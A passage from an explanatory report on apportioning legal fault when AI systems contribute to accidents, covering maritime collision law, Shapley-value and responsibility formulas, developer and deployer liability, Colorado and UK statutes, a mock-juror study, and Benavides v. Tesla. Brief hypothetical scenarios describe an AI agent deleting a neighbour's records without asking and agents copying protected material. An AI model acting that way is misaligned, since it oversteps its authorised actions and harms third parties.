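| 70:30 | $6.52 million | $0.76 million | $5.76 million |

Before interest and costs, the Supreme Court's ruling saved the *Ever Smart*'s owners about $1.18 million, and the options the judge hesitated between at the end differed by about $590,000.

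The *Alexandra 1*'s owners had offered in October 2015 to settle at exactly 70:30, according to a later ruling on costs, *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited* (Teare, 2022). The *Ever Smart*'s owners did not accept, and they had to pay the other side's costs of the first trial and the 2021 rehearing because the court's rules protect a party whose offer is at least as generous as the judgment. The *Alexandra 1*'s owners spent more than £710,000 on the Supreme Court appeal and the rehearing alone.

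### How far judges would agree

In a House of Lords case about two ships, the *British Fame* and the *MacGregor*, Lord Wright described apportionment as a matter of proportion, balance and relative emphasis, on which "there may well be differences of opinion by different minds". Appeal courts therefore rarely alter a judge's percentages if they accept the judge's findings about who did what. According to another speech in the case, quoted in *British Fame v MacGregor (‘The MacGregor’)*, the circumstances "must be very exceptional indeed" to justify such a change.

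This saves a great deal of litigation, but it also means that two judges could divide the same loss differently and both decisions would stand. The grounding of the *George Livanos* gives some idea of the possible spread. The trial judge put that ship's share of the fault at 50%. CMI's *George Livanos Owners v Miraflores Owners and Abadesa Owners* records that the Court of Appeal reduced it to 25%, though one of its three judges would have left it at 50%. The House of Lords then raised it to 40%. Part of the spread came from disagreements about the law, so it probably overstates how much judges differ when they apply the same method. The settlement offer in the *Ever Smart* case suggests that the division can be predictable, since one side's lawyers had predicted the final split before any trial.

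Consistency matters more when the same software runs on hundreds of ships or cars. A developer cannot easily decide whether an improvement is worth its cost if similar accidents produce shares of 20% in one court and 50% in another. But some variation is proper, because the court divides the loss by comparing the two parties' faults. The share for the same late turn should be smaller if the other ship's skipper was drunk than if he made a slight misjudgement.

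Teare doubted the value of comparing one collision with another because the facts always differ. That objection is weaker for software, since two ships running the same software version may make nearly the same mistake in nearly the same situation. A court could start from the percentage set in the earlier case and adjust it for the human counterpart's conduct. Japanese courts and insurers already do something similar for road accidents, using published tables of standard fault percentages with adjustments for particular facts.

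A reviewer will learn more from the reasoning behind an apportionment than from the exact number. A difference of five percentage points between two careful people is not evidence of an error. A reviewer has more reason for concern if the decision counts the same fault twice, ignores a fault's effect on the damage, or gives a percentage without comparing the parties.

### Dividing a loss by formula

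A formula would give the same answer every time. The best-known candidate is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. It can also divide a loss among parties who caused it together. The method adds their failures one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, it assigns the whole loss to the party whose failure makes the harm occur. A party's share is the fraction of orders in which it is assigned the loss.

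The skipper's failure to give way, the software's late turn and the supervisor's missed alert can be arranged in six orders, and the resulting percentages depend on which of these failures were necessary for the collision.

| Order in which the failures are added | Who pays if all three were necessary | Who pays if the skipper's failure plus either other was enough |
|---|---|---|
| Skipper, software, supervisor | Supervisor | Software |
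| Skipper, supervisor, software | Software | Supervisor |
| Software, skipper, supervisor | Supervisor | Skipper |
| Software, supervisor, skipper | Skipper | Skipper |
| Supervisor, skipper, software | Software | Skipper |
| Supervisor, software, skipper | Skipper | Skipper |
| **Shares of skipper, software and supervisor** | **1/3, 1/3, 1/3** | **2/3, 1/6, 1/6** |

The running example fits the middle column, because either an earlier turn or a prompt response by the supervisor would have prevented the collision. The right-hand column would apply if avoiding the collision had required both a timely turn and the supervisor slowing the freighter down. Correcting only one of the freighter's two failures would then not have prevented the collision, so a simple "but for" test would find that neither was a cause. Each failure would still receive a share under the Shapley value.

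*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) proposes a different measure, based on the smallest number of other things, *k*, that would have to change before a party's conduct made the difference between harm and no harm. The party's *degree of responsibility* is 1 ÷ (*k* + 1). In an election won by six votes to five, each winning voter could have changed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. If the vote was eleven to nil, five others would have had to switch before one voter's choice mattered, so *k* is 5 and the degree is 1/6.

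When all three failures were necessary, the skipper, the software and the supervisor each have a degree of 1. When the skipper's failure plus either other was enough, the skipper has a degree of 1 and the other two have 1/2. The degrees don't add up to 1 in either case, so a court would have to rescale them. In the second case, the shares would then be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, whereas the Shapley value gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so choosing between the formulas means deciding who should pay more.

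Either formula can help a court assess causative potency, because to apply it the court must state which combinations of failures would have caused the collision. But neither formula measures how serious a failure was, so the supervisor's share is the same whether the supervisor was watching a film or dealing with a fire on another ship.

Another problem with the Shapley value is that it always divides the loss equally between two parties if both faults were necessary for the collision. The 1910 Convention abandoned that rule. In the *Ever Smart* case, either ship could have prevented the collision by following its own rule, so the formula would divide liability for the collision 50:50, and the *Ever Smart*'s owners would pay nothing extra for their master's failure to keep a look-out. A court could include the effect of speed by estimating the damage under each combination of faults, but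 this would still leave out the seriousness of that failure.

The result also depends on how the court counts the parties. The skipper bears half of the loss if the court counts the freighter as one party, but a third if it counts the software and the supervisor separately, even though nobody's conduct has changed. Brandon's warning against counting faults also applies to a formula that counts parties.

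Researchers have tried to add some of what is missing. Chockler and Halpern define a separate *degree of blame*, which depends on what a party believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none knows who. The one with the live bullet has full responsibility for the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) measures a group's blame by how much the group could have expected to reduce the risk of harm, taking account of the burden of acting differently. It then uses the Shapley value to divide that blame among the members.

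These measures come closer to what a judge means by blameworthiness. But someone still has to put numbers on what the supervisor believed and how burdensome an earlier turn would have been, and the parties to a lawsuit would dispute those numbers as much as the percentages.

The formula used to divide blame can also affect incentives. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) studied agents that make a series of decisions together. They found that the Shapley value does not always reward an agent for improving its performance. The Banzhaf index, another common formula, can assign more total blame than there is loss to divide. Their method avoids these problems but leaves some of the loss unassigned, which would not suit a court that has to divide all of it.

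A court could multiply each party's causal share by a score for seriousness. If the skipper and the freighter contributed equally and the skipper's fault was one and a half times as serious, the result would be 60:40. The calculation is easy to check, but the court must still choose the figure of one and a half by the kind of judgement that Brandon's method requires. Formulas may therefore be most useful for settling large numbers of small, similar claims, where a detailed comparison would cost more than the loss.

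### Why the running example comes out at 60:40

The fishing vessel should bear the larger share. Its skipper broke the rule for a defined situation and created a danger that he could have removed with an ordinary turn at any time until the ships were very close. The freighter's side only failed to react properly. Nothing suggests that either ship's speed made the damage worse, so causative potency depends on how much each side's fault contributed to the collision itself, and the skipper's contributed more.

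The two sides are closer in blameworthiness. The skipper's failure was serious, but there is no evidence that it was deliberate. The freighter's side missed two opportunities to prevent the collision. Its software detected the problem in daylight and good visibility but turned late, in an emergency that its developer should have planned for. Its supervisor also missed the alert, despite having enough time to respond.

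Equal fault would give too little weight to the skipper having created the danger. If the skipper were twice as much at fault, the freighter's side would bear only 33%, which seems too low for a ship that had detected the danger and had time to avoid it. One and a half times as much is a reasonable figure between these two, and gives 60% to the fishing vessel and 40% to the freighter. The freighter's share is at the top of the range for stand-on vessels in the six cases that the *Ever Smart*'s owners cited. It is also twice the 20% given to the *Afina I*, which turned late too but kept a good look-out and had no one on board who missed an alert.

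Another judge might choose 55:45 or 65:35. The combined loss is $6 million, so each percentage point is worth $60,000. New evidence could justify a larger change. If the developer knew that the software turned late and released it anyway, or if the operator left nobody on watch, the freighter's side could bear half the fault or more. If the skipper saw the freighter and risked crossing ahead of it, the fishing vessel's share could rise to 70% or 75%.

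## Dividing the AI side's share among developer, deployer and supervisor

In the running example, the freighter's side bears 40% of the fault, which the operator and the developer must share. Maritime courts seldom have to divide a ship's share further. They attribute the fault to the vessel, hold the owner liable, and leave the owner to seek reimbursement later from whoever made the mistake.

### Whose mistakes count as the ship's

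A crew's mistakes count as the ship's because the crew works for the owner. Article 5 of the 1910 Collision Convention extends this to pilots, the local experts who guide ships through difficult waters. The owner is liable for a pilot's fault even if the law required the ship to take one. English law excused owners in that situation until the Pilotage Act 1913. An owner who pays for a pilot's mistake is unlikely to recover much of the money, because British law caps an authorised pilot's liability at £1,000, as Carey notes.

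Remote supervisors fit this scheme easily. In a paper for the IMO, the Comité Maritime International (2024) concluded that courts would usually treat a remote operator like a master or officer on watch, because where someone does the job rarely matters. Letting owners escape liability by contracting out control of a ship would be a major change in maritime law. Carey likewise concludes that an owner is liable for mistakes by employees of a specialist firm such as Massterly, which runs autonomous ships from a centre ashore, because the firm acts as the owner's agent.

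The CMI participants who met in 2025 thought that Article 5 would also cover a pilot who advises a ship from the shore, because it does not require the pilot to be on board. They were less sure about a coastal state that directed all the ships in an area, much as air traffic controllers direct aircraft. In that case, the state should take on more of the responsibility.

### Software suppliers and shipyards

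The owner's liability for a software supplier is much less certain. Many countries hold owners liable for some people outside their workforce, but often only if the owner has some insight into the work or control over it. The Comité Maritime International therefore expects that in most cases owners will not be liable for software developers and shipyards, although an autonomous ship cannot operate safely without them.

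In English law, an owner is liable for the acts of an independent contractor only if it chose the contractor carelessly. To decide whose worker someone is, courts look at who controls how the work is done. Carey cites a case in which a harbour board hired out a crane and its driver to a stevedoring company. The contract called the driver the company's servant, but the House of Lords held the board liable for his negligence because only the board could tell him how to work the crane. The freighter's operator is in a similar position to the stevedoring company, because it tells the software where to go, but the developer decided how the software avoids other ships.

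An operator that chose a reputable developer might therefore owe nothing for a software error. IUMI, the marine insurers' international association, described this gap in 2018. The Convention is written as if either a ship is at fault or nobody is, and it has no provision for a contractor whose mistake causes the collision. IUMI saw three ways a court might respond. The table applies them to a version of the running example in which the skipper did nothing wrong and a software error was the only cause.

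| The court's approach | What the skipper receives for a $5 million loss |
|---|---|
| Divide liability equally, as Article 4 does when nobody can establish the degrees of fault | $2 million, after paying half of the freighter's $1 million loss |
| Leave each loss where it fell, as Article 2 does when no ship is at fault | Nothing |
| Apply national negligence or product law instead of the Convention | Up to $5 million, if the skipper can prove a claim |

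The CMI participants saw less of a problem, because a court that accepted defective software as the ship's own fault would not have to identify a negligent individual. Some countries already treat a ship's hidden defects this way. The treaty on international road haulage similarly prevents a carrier from escaping liability by blaming a defective vehicle.

This broader reading seems better. An owner must pay for a compulsory pilot it did not choose, so it should presumably also pay for software it chose and profits from. The Comité Maritime International also started from the principle that autonomous ships should not leave victims worse off than crewed ships do, and the narrow reading would often leave them worse off. The best counterargument is that a developer, unlike a pilot guiding one ship on one day, writes code years in advance for a whole fleet, which makes it more like a coastal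 state directing every ship in an area. The running example uses the broader reading, so the freighter's 40% includes the software's faults.

### Why recourse claims have been rare

An owner that has paid a victim may bring a recourse claim against a builder or supplier. The claim can rest on their contract or, in England, on a 1978 statute that lets a party who has paid recover a fair share from anyone else liable for the same damage. Victims can also sue a manufacturer directly, because the Convention does not make the shipowner the only possible defendant. The CMI participants observed that victims hardly ever do this, possibly because such claims are difficult.

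Proof is one difficulty, because the claimant must find the error in code that hundreds of programmers may have worked on and then connect it to the accident. If they wrote the code many years earlier, the time limit for suing may have passed.

Contracts also limit what suppliers and managers have to pay. A shipyard typically promises to repair defects for about a year and excludes most other losses. A standard ship management contract that Carey quotes protects the manager even from claims over a crew's gross negligence, unless the manager failed in its own duties in supplying the crew. A software supplier may go further and require the shipowner to indemnify it, which means repaying whatever it has to pay a victim. If the skipper sued a developer with such a contract and won, the shipowner would have to repay the developer. That amount could exceed the legal cap on the shipowner's own liability,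 since the cap does not protect manufacturers.

Recourse may become more common with AI agents because logs and replays make some errors easier to prove. If the same flaw affects 200 ships, their insurers can also share the cost of proving it.

### Two designs for AI agents

A legislature could make the deployer pay the AI side's whole share, then let it recover the developer's part from the developer. Or it could have the court assign each firm its own percentage in the victim's lawsuit.

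Paying through the deployer is simpler for the victim. The skipper knows whose ship hit his, but not who wrote the software or whether a person was in control at the time. Control may pass between the software and a human several times in one voyage, so the skipper should not have to find out who had control to know whom to sue.

The main argument for separate percentages is that the developer controls the design. The deployer decides where the agent works, who watches it and whether to install updates, but usually only the developer can correct the agent's behaviour, and it can do so for every customer at once. If the deployer pays first and its recourse claim against the developer fails, the developer has less reason to fix software that turns late.

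The developer also has the best information, including test results and the means to replay an accident. A deployer can ask for access to these when it negotiates the contract, which a victim cannot do. But if the developer is a defendant in the victim's case, the court can order it to disclose them, and the developer and deployer each have a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Which party is better able to pay varies with the industry. Shipowners normally carry liability insurance, while one large claim could bankrupt a young navigation company and leave the victim without full compensation. But a small shop that uses an AI purchasing agent may have far less money than the firm that built the agent.

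Separate percentages can avoid a second lawsuit and the risk that a second court will reach different findings. But they also make the victim sit through a technical dispute between two firms. In the Air Canada chatbot case, the tribunal awarded about C$650 in damages, which would not have paid for an expert to examine the chatbot's design.

A large developer can use its bargaining power to defeat either design, by refusing to accept recourse claims or by insisting on an indemnity that moves its percentage back to the deployer. Carey would still direct claims to the shipowner, with a cap, because unlimited exposure could make developers' insurance so expensive that nobody could afford the technology. Carey concedes that this might weaken the law's deterrent against bad design.

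The most promising arrangement combines the two designs. An insured deployer would pay the victim, and a court or arbitrator would then divide the cost between the firms by fault, under a rule their contract could not override. If the deployer is small and uninsured, the developer should pay first.

### Colorado's rule for discrimination claims

Colorado has adopted separate percentages for one kind of claim. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed SB 26-189 on May 14, 2026. The act covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and health care. Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act* (2026) explains how it divides liability when someone sues for unlawful discrimination under state law:

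- The court allocates fault between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. The act adds no joint and several liability beyond what existing law allows.
- The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted for.
- A contract clause that shields a firm from liability for its own part in the discrimination is void. The exception is for a developer that supplied the required documentation and whose customer used the tool in an unintended way.

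Suppose an employer buys a program to rank job applicants. The program ranks older applicants lower because of how the developer trained it, and the employer never checks the results. Both firms could bear a share of the liability, and the developer could not use an indemnity to pass its share to the employer. If the employer used the program to choose whom to dismiss, a use the developer had never offered or advertised, the developer would owe nothing.

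The intended-use test gives developers a reason to describe their products narrowly. The act limits this tactic by counting advertising as well as documentation, so a developer cannot market a tool for every personnel decision and then exclude most of those uses in the manual. The case is harder when a deployer uses a tool for its intended purpose but ignores the instructions for monitoring it. The relative-fault rule suits that case better than a complete defence for the developer would.

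The act's scope is narrow. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, it creates no new private right to sue, and its fault rule applies to civil actions alleging unlawful discrimination. It does not govern how courts divide the cost of a car crash, a ship collision or a mistaken purchase.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) confirmed in late November that the start date is January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine had warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. Businesses have also asked for more time. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) objected that the state attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapt. That offer concerns the state's own enforcement,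 so it would not stop an applicant from bringing a discrimination claim under existing law.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 identifies who is responsible for a self-driving car before any accident. Each authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. A person in the car who is able to take over, called the *user-in-charge*, is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. If the car asks them to take over, the immunity ends when the time allowed for doing so runs out. A vehicle with no user-in-charge needs a licensed operator to oversee its journeys.

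These duties mainly concern regulation and criminal law. An earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. When an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and may then claim from anyone else who is liable. The payment is reduced if the victim was careless. This resembles the design in which the deployer pays first, except that here the insurer does. Neither statute contains a formula for dividing the cost between the developer and the operator.

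The government announced in June 2025 that it planned to bring the 2024 Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027, after small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services starting in spring 2026.

### Why the AI agent cannot hold a share

A court could call the freighter's software careless, but the software has no money and can't be sued. If the court assigned 15% of the fault to the software itself and liability was several, the skipper couldn't recover $750,000 of the $5 million loss from anyone. Assigning fault to the software also wouldn't make it behave any better.

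*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) reviews proposals to make advanced AI systems legal persons. One proposal would treat them like limited companies and require them to carry insurance. The European Parliament once recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for sophisticated robots, but the European Commission did not adopt the idea, and Idaho and Utah have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Critics fear that developers would avoid liability by shifting it to AI systems with few assets.

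Roman law had a partial precedent. An enslaved person had no legal personality but could trade with a fund called a *peculium*. Creditors could sue the master up to the value of the fund, or in full if the master had ordered the transaction. A fund for an AI agent would work similarly. The firm that supplied the money would bear the loss, and the agent's legal personhood would only cap the amount.

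A court can still find that the software was at fault, as long as it makes clear who pays. The Comité Maritime International points out that French law and the systems based on it already accept that an object can be at fault.

### Tracing fault through the agent's behaviour

Mukherjee and Chang propose *operational agency*, a method that uses an AI system's behaviour and design as evidence about the people behind it. The method examines three features, each a proxy for a traditional element of fault.

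| Feature of the system | What it stands in for | Evidence in the freighter's case |
|---|---|---|
| The goals it pursues | Intent | How the developer weighed delay and fuel against distance from other ships |
| What it can predict | Foresight | When the software first calculated that the ships might collide |
| Its safeguards | Care | Whether the alert repeated, and what the software did if nobody answered |

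The court then draws a graph in which people, firms and AI agents are points and arrows show who influenced whom. It gives each arrow a weight, such as heavy, moderate or light. An AI agent cannot hold liability, so the court follows the arrows back from the agent to people and firms.

In the main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy protected material. The developer's responsibility is heavy if the agent's logs contained warnings of probable copyright infringement and its design let it continue anyway. The user's responsibility is light if the request was innocent, but heavy if the user told the agent to bypass a competitor's access restrictions.

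For the freighter, this method produces evidence against both firms. The alert proves that the software had recognised the danger, so a long wait between the alert and the turn counts against the developer. A record that the alert appeared promptly on the supervisor's screen counts against the operator.

Mukherjee and Chang would hold a developer responsible for knowing what its system could predict, including risks described in the training data. This standard is open to objection because a large language model's training data describes almost every kind of accident, so nearly any harm could become foreseeable. It would also give developers a reason to build systems that record fewer warnings.

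Mukherjee and Chang's analysis of the Cruise accident also relies on hindsight. They cite the company's recall as confirmation that it should have known of the flaw, but Cruise filed the recall a month after the accident, and American evidence rules generally bar claimants from using later safety measures to prove negligence. Their examples of safer designs come from a Waymo guide dated the same month as the accident and a Mobileye document from 2024, but a court would need to know what was feasible when Cruise put the car on the road.

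The Cruise case is also of little help in dividing fault between firms, because Cruise both built and operated the car. Mukherjee and Chang's housing example is a better test. Rental applicants alleged that SafeRent's screening scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic people with housing vouchers. SafeRent had designed the scores, and landlords had chosen to use them. Mukherjee and Chang treat the design and the choice to use it as separate failures, but the case settled, so there are no percentages to compare.

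They accept that some behaviour may not be traceable to any particular design choice. For instance, an agent may pick up a harmful strategy from thousands of others on a platform built for AI agents. Under their method, there is no fault if a reasonable developer could not have foreseen the harm and the safeguards were sound.

Even in a clear case, heavy and light arrows cannot be converted into percentages. Operational agency works best as a checklist of evidence for maritime judges, who already compare causative potency and blameworthiness.

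### Splitting the freighter's 40 points

The operator should bear 25 of the freighter's 40 percentage points and the developer 15. The operator's share includes its supervisor's lapse.

The two firms are about equal in causative potency, since correcting either one's failure would have prevented the collision. They differ in blameworthiness. The alert reached the control centre with enough time to act, and watching for alerts was the supervisor's job. The operator had also organised the watch so that nobody else acted when one person missed an alert. The developer's software detected the danger and sent the alert, but it waited too long before turning. Nothing suggests that the developer knew about this flaw when it sold the software.

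On these facts, the operator is about 1.7 times as much at fault as the developer. Equal shares of 20 points would also be defensible, since a judge might think that software that can steer the ship should never depend on a person noticing an alert. Moving five points from one firm to the other shifts $300,000 of liability.

A British collision court would normally decide only the 60:40 division between the ships, and the operator would have to pursue the developer separately for its 15 points. An American court might assign all three shares at once. It should then compare the parties individually, as the House of Lords did with the three tankers in the Scheldt. On these figures, the skipper was 2.4 times as much at fault as the operator and four times as much as the developer. Both ratios are plausible, since the skipper created the danger.

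Different facts would change the split between the firms. If the alert had left the supervisor only ten seconds to respond, most of the 40 points should move to the developer. If the operator had ignored an update that made the software turn earlier, or had told one supervisor to watch a dozen ships, most of the points should stay with the operator.

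## How jurors divide blame when a machine is involved

After a ship collision, a specialist judge usually decides what percentage of the fault each ship bears, often with advice from nautical assessors. In an American lawsuit over a self-driving car or a chatbot, a lay jury often divides the fault. Most jurors have never done this before, and they normally write their percentages on a verdict form without giving reasons. A reviewer can see that a jury assigned a driver 67% of the fault, but can't tell whether the jury counted one mistake twice.

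Most of what is known about how people assign percentages of blame comes from experiments. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a juror's task. Earlier studies help explain its results.

### Earlier experiments on blame for machines

The earlier findings seem to conflict. *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad and colleagues, 2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one, whether human or machine. When both did, people blamed the machine less. A year later, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers in every situation they tested.

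Nguyen and colleagues point out that the two studies made different comparisons. Awad and colleagues compared two drivers in the same car, while the later study compared a machine driving alone with a human driving alone. Both results can therefore be right. A jury may be too hard on the company behind a driverless taxi and too easy on the company behind a car that a human is supposed to supervise.

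People also judge blame and payment separately. In a 2023 study by Lima and colleagues, people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. In a 2000 book on civil juries, Hans found that jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals, but were also suspicious of injured people who sued. In an AI case, the first attitude could increase a company's share of the blame and the second could reduce it.

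### The mock-juror experiment

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and taught them a simplified version of the negligence test. Each participant judged two of four scenarios. In every scenario, the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the person who had used an AI system and the company that had built and released it.

| Scenario | What happened | Did the company help cause the harm? | Answers that blamed the AI system itself |
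|---|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan cloned an influencer's voice, once with AI and otherwise with older software, and posted the recordings. A scammer played one to her husband, who paid a ransom without calling her. | No evidence of it | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet and a friend's advice to fast. He ignored the AI system's warning to see a doctor. | No | 9.5% |
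| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers. | Yes | 39.6% |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner told an AI agent to fix a slow website. It deleted a neighbouring shop's records from their shared server without asking. | Yes | 37.1% |

The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system.
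2. They learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault. They then divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned how the law would turn their percentages into payments, and divided the fault once more while a calculator displayed the sums.

In the first phase, 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one scenario. Their ratings of AI's ability to plan or feel pain barely predicted how much fault they gave it, so blaming it had little to do with thinking it had a mind. One participant assigned the AI agent 65% of the fault for the deleted records and saw no reason to blame the company separately, because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". A court would probably reject that reasoning, because the company built the agent and could have made it ask before deleting files.

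Participants were better at ranking the parties by fault than at assigning percentages. They had answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party contributed to the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. When their answers implied that one party was more at fault than another, they gave that party at least as large a share in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. When their answers for two parties were identical, the shares they gave were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, against 27% by chance. Some of that spread is reasonable, because yes-or-no answers don't show how serious a fault was. Still, a jury's judgment of who was most to blame is probably more reliable than its exact percentages.

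### Where the AI system's share went

Nguyen and colleagues use the term *blame leakage* for blame that moves from the AI system to the victim or the user instead of to the company. For example, three participants began with the same division of fault for the leaked manuscript and then had to reassign the AI system's 15%. The last two columns apply their answers to the $100,000 loss, assuming the user has no money.

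| | Author (victim) | Company | Editor (user) | AI system | Author collects under several liability | Author collects under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | | |
| Participant 167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Participant 099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Participant 033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | | $30,000 | $75,000 |

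Participant 167 moved the AI system's whole share to the company. Participant 099 scaled up the other three shares in proportion. Participant 033 more than doubled the author's share and reduced the company's, even though the company had built the system that leaked the novel.

Measured against the first approach, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, or 73%. Measured against proportional rescaling, it leaked in 26 of 95, or 27%. (Rescaling is impossible for the two answers that had put all the fault on the AI system.)

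Which figure to use depends on who should answer for the software. When one wrongdoer cannot pay, American courts often rescale the remaining shares in proportion, but that wrongdoer is usually independent of the others. An AI system is the company's own product, and good legal reasons support assigning its share to a firm behind it. If the software's fault counts as the company's, even participant 099 assigned some of the blame to the author.

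The 73% figure is still too high as a measure of error. About a quarter of the answers that blamed the AI system came from the fake kidnapping and the weight-loss plan, where the company had not helped cause the harm, so moving blame to the user or the victim could be correct. The experiment also had no group that repeated the task with the AI system still on the list, so some participants may have changed their minds for reasons other than its removal. They had not forgotten their earlier answers, because they could see them.

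Participants also learned that the AI system could not bear fault, but not who was responsible for its mistakes. A judge could tell jurors that a company's share of fault includes the faults of its software. Nguyen and colleagues did not test such an instruction, but it would be easy to give and might prevent much of the leakage.

### When jurors can see the money

Under some legal rules, a small change in fault can greatly change the payment, so a juror who sympathises with a victim might adjust the percentages to get the desired amount. In the third phase, about a third of the participants learned only rules under which payments rise and fall smoothly with fault. The rest learned one of four rules with a threshold: the all-or-nothing bar, comparative negligence with a bar at 50% of the fault, joint and several liability, or joint and several liability only for defendants with at least 51%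 of the fault.

People crossed a threshold in only 10 of 258 answers under these rules, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had not heard the rules. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself, but together they raised the proportion of findings on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

The jurors who did cross the 50% line never mentioned the money in their explanations. One raised the company's share for the leaked manuscript from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that the company had led the editor to believe the file would be safe, which was not in the scenario. Another cut a victim's share from 50% to 49% and repeated the previous explanation almost word for word. A judge who asked such jurors for their reasons would probably not learn why they had changed their numbers.

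Real juries may respond more strongly than mock juries because they meet the injured person and lawyers have weeks to make them care about the outcome. Best and Donohue (2012) compared verdicts across American states and found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault where that would bar recovery. Cases differ between states, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

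Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who negligently deploy or use generative AI. If the user had no money, this would raise the author's payment in participant 033's case from $30,000 to $75,000. It would not undo the shift of 15 points of blame to the author, and it would not help at all in the 23 of 97 answers where blame moved only to the victim. It could also make a small company that was 1% at fault pay nearly all the damages. Nguyen and colleagues accept that this might slow innovation by smaller firms, but think stronger incentives for safety are worth it. They note that Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution.

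The study provides limited evidence that jurors would not abuse the rule. Participants did not know who could afford to pay, whereas real jurors can often guess that a software company is richer than its customer. Unlike most American adults, all participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and they had completed at least 100 earlier studies on the website. They also worked alone, but a jury has to agree on its numbers, and discussion might correct an answer such as participant 033's or spread it to the others. Each scenario gave settled facts in a single paragraph, while much of a real trial is a dispute about what happened.

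### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. McGee dropped a phone and bent to look for it. The car ran a stop sign, went through the intersection at about 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2026), and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

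An earlier jury had cleared Tesla entirely in a fatal Autopilot case, but the driver in that case had been drinking. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that *Benavides* was the first such case in which the victim was a third party. The jury therefore could not resolve it by blaming the plaintiff.

The claimants argued that the car had three design defects: Autopilot could operate on roads unsuited to it, the car had no camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and it did not brake automatically for obstacles outside its lane (*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, 2026). In August 2025 a Miami jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School, 2025).

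News reports put the verdict at $329 million, or $243 million without McGee's share of the compensation. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) gives the parents' damages, and Tesla's motion to overturn the verdict (Tesla, 2025) gives Angulo's.

| | Jury's figure | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
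| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| **Total** | **$329 million** | **$242.6 million** |

McGee's 67% share of the compensation is about $86 million. McGee had already settled with the claimants. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, Tesla reportedly rejected a $60 million settlement before the trial.

A maritime judge might well have reached similar percentages. McGee broke a rule written for a specific situation, created the danger and could have removed it by looking up, so finding McGee twice as much at fault as Tesla is reasonable. The result also fits the finding by Awad and colleagues that people blame the human more than the machine when both make mistakes. But McGee's conduct was bad enough to explain the split without any bias, and we can't tell from one verdict whether bias played a part.

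The punitive damages are harder to compare with a maritime apportionment, because they are meant to punish and the jury's percentages did not reduce them. A percentage measures one party's fault against another's, so a company could behave very badly and still receive 33% if the driver behaved even worse. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that a jury which mainly blamed the driver had no basis for punishing the company, but Tesla's share of the fault does not settle whether its conduct was bad enough to deserve punishment.

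Tesla argued in its motion that McGee alone caused the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and admitted that paying attention would have prevented the collision. These facts do not rule out the car's design as a second cause. Tesla's stronger argument was that no car on sale in 2019 would have avoided a crash like this. It also complained that jurors had heard prejudicial evidence about Elon Musk's predictions, other accidents and the company's handling of the crash data. Since the jury gave no reasons, nobody can tell how much of the 33% reflects the car's design rather than dislike of the company.

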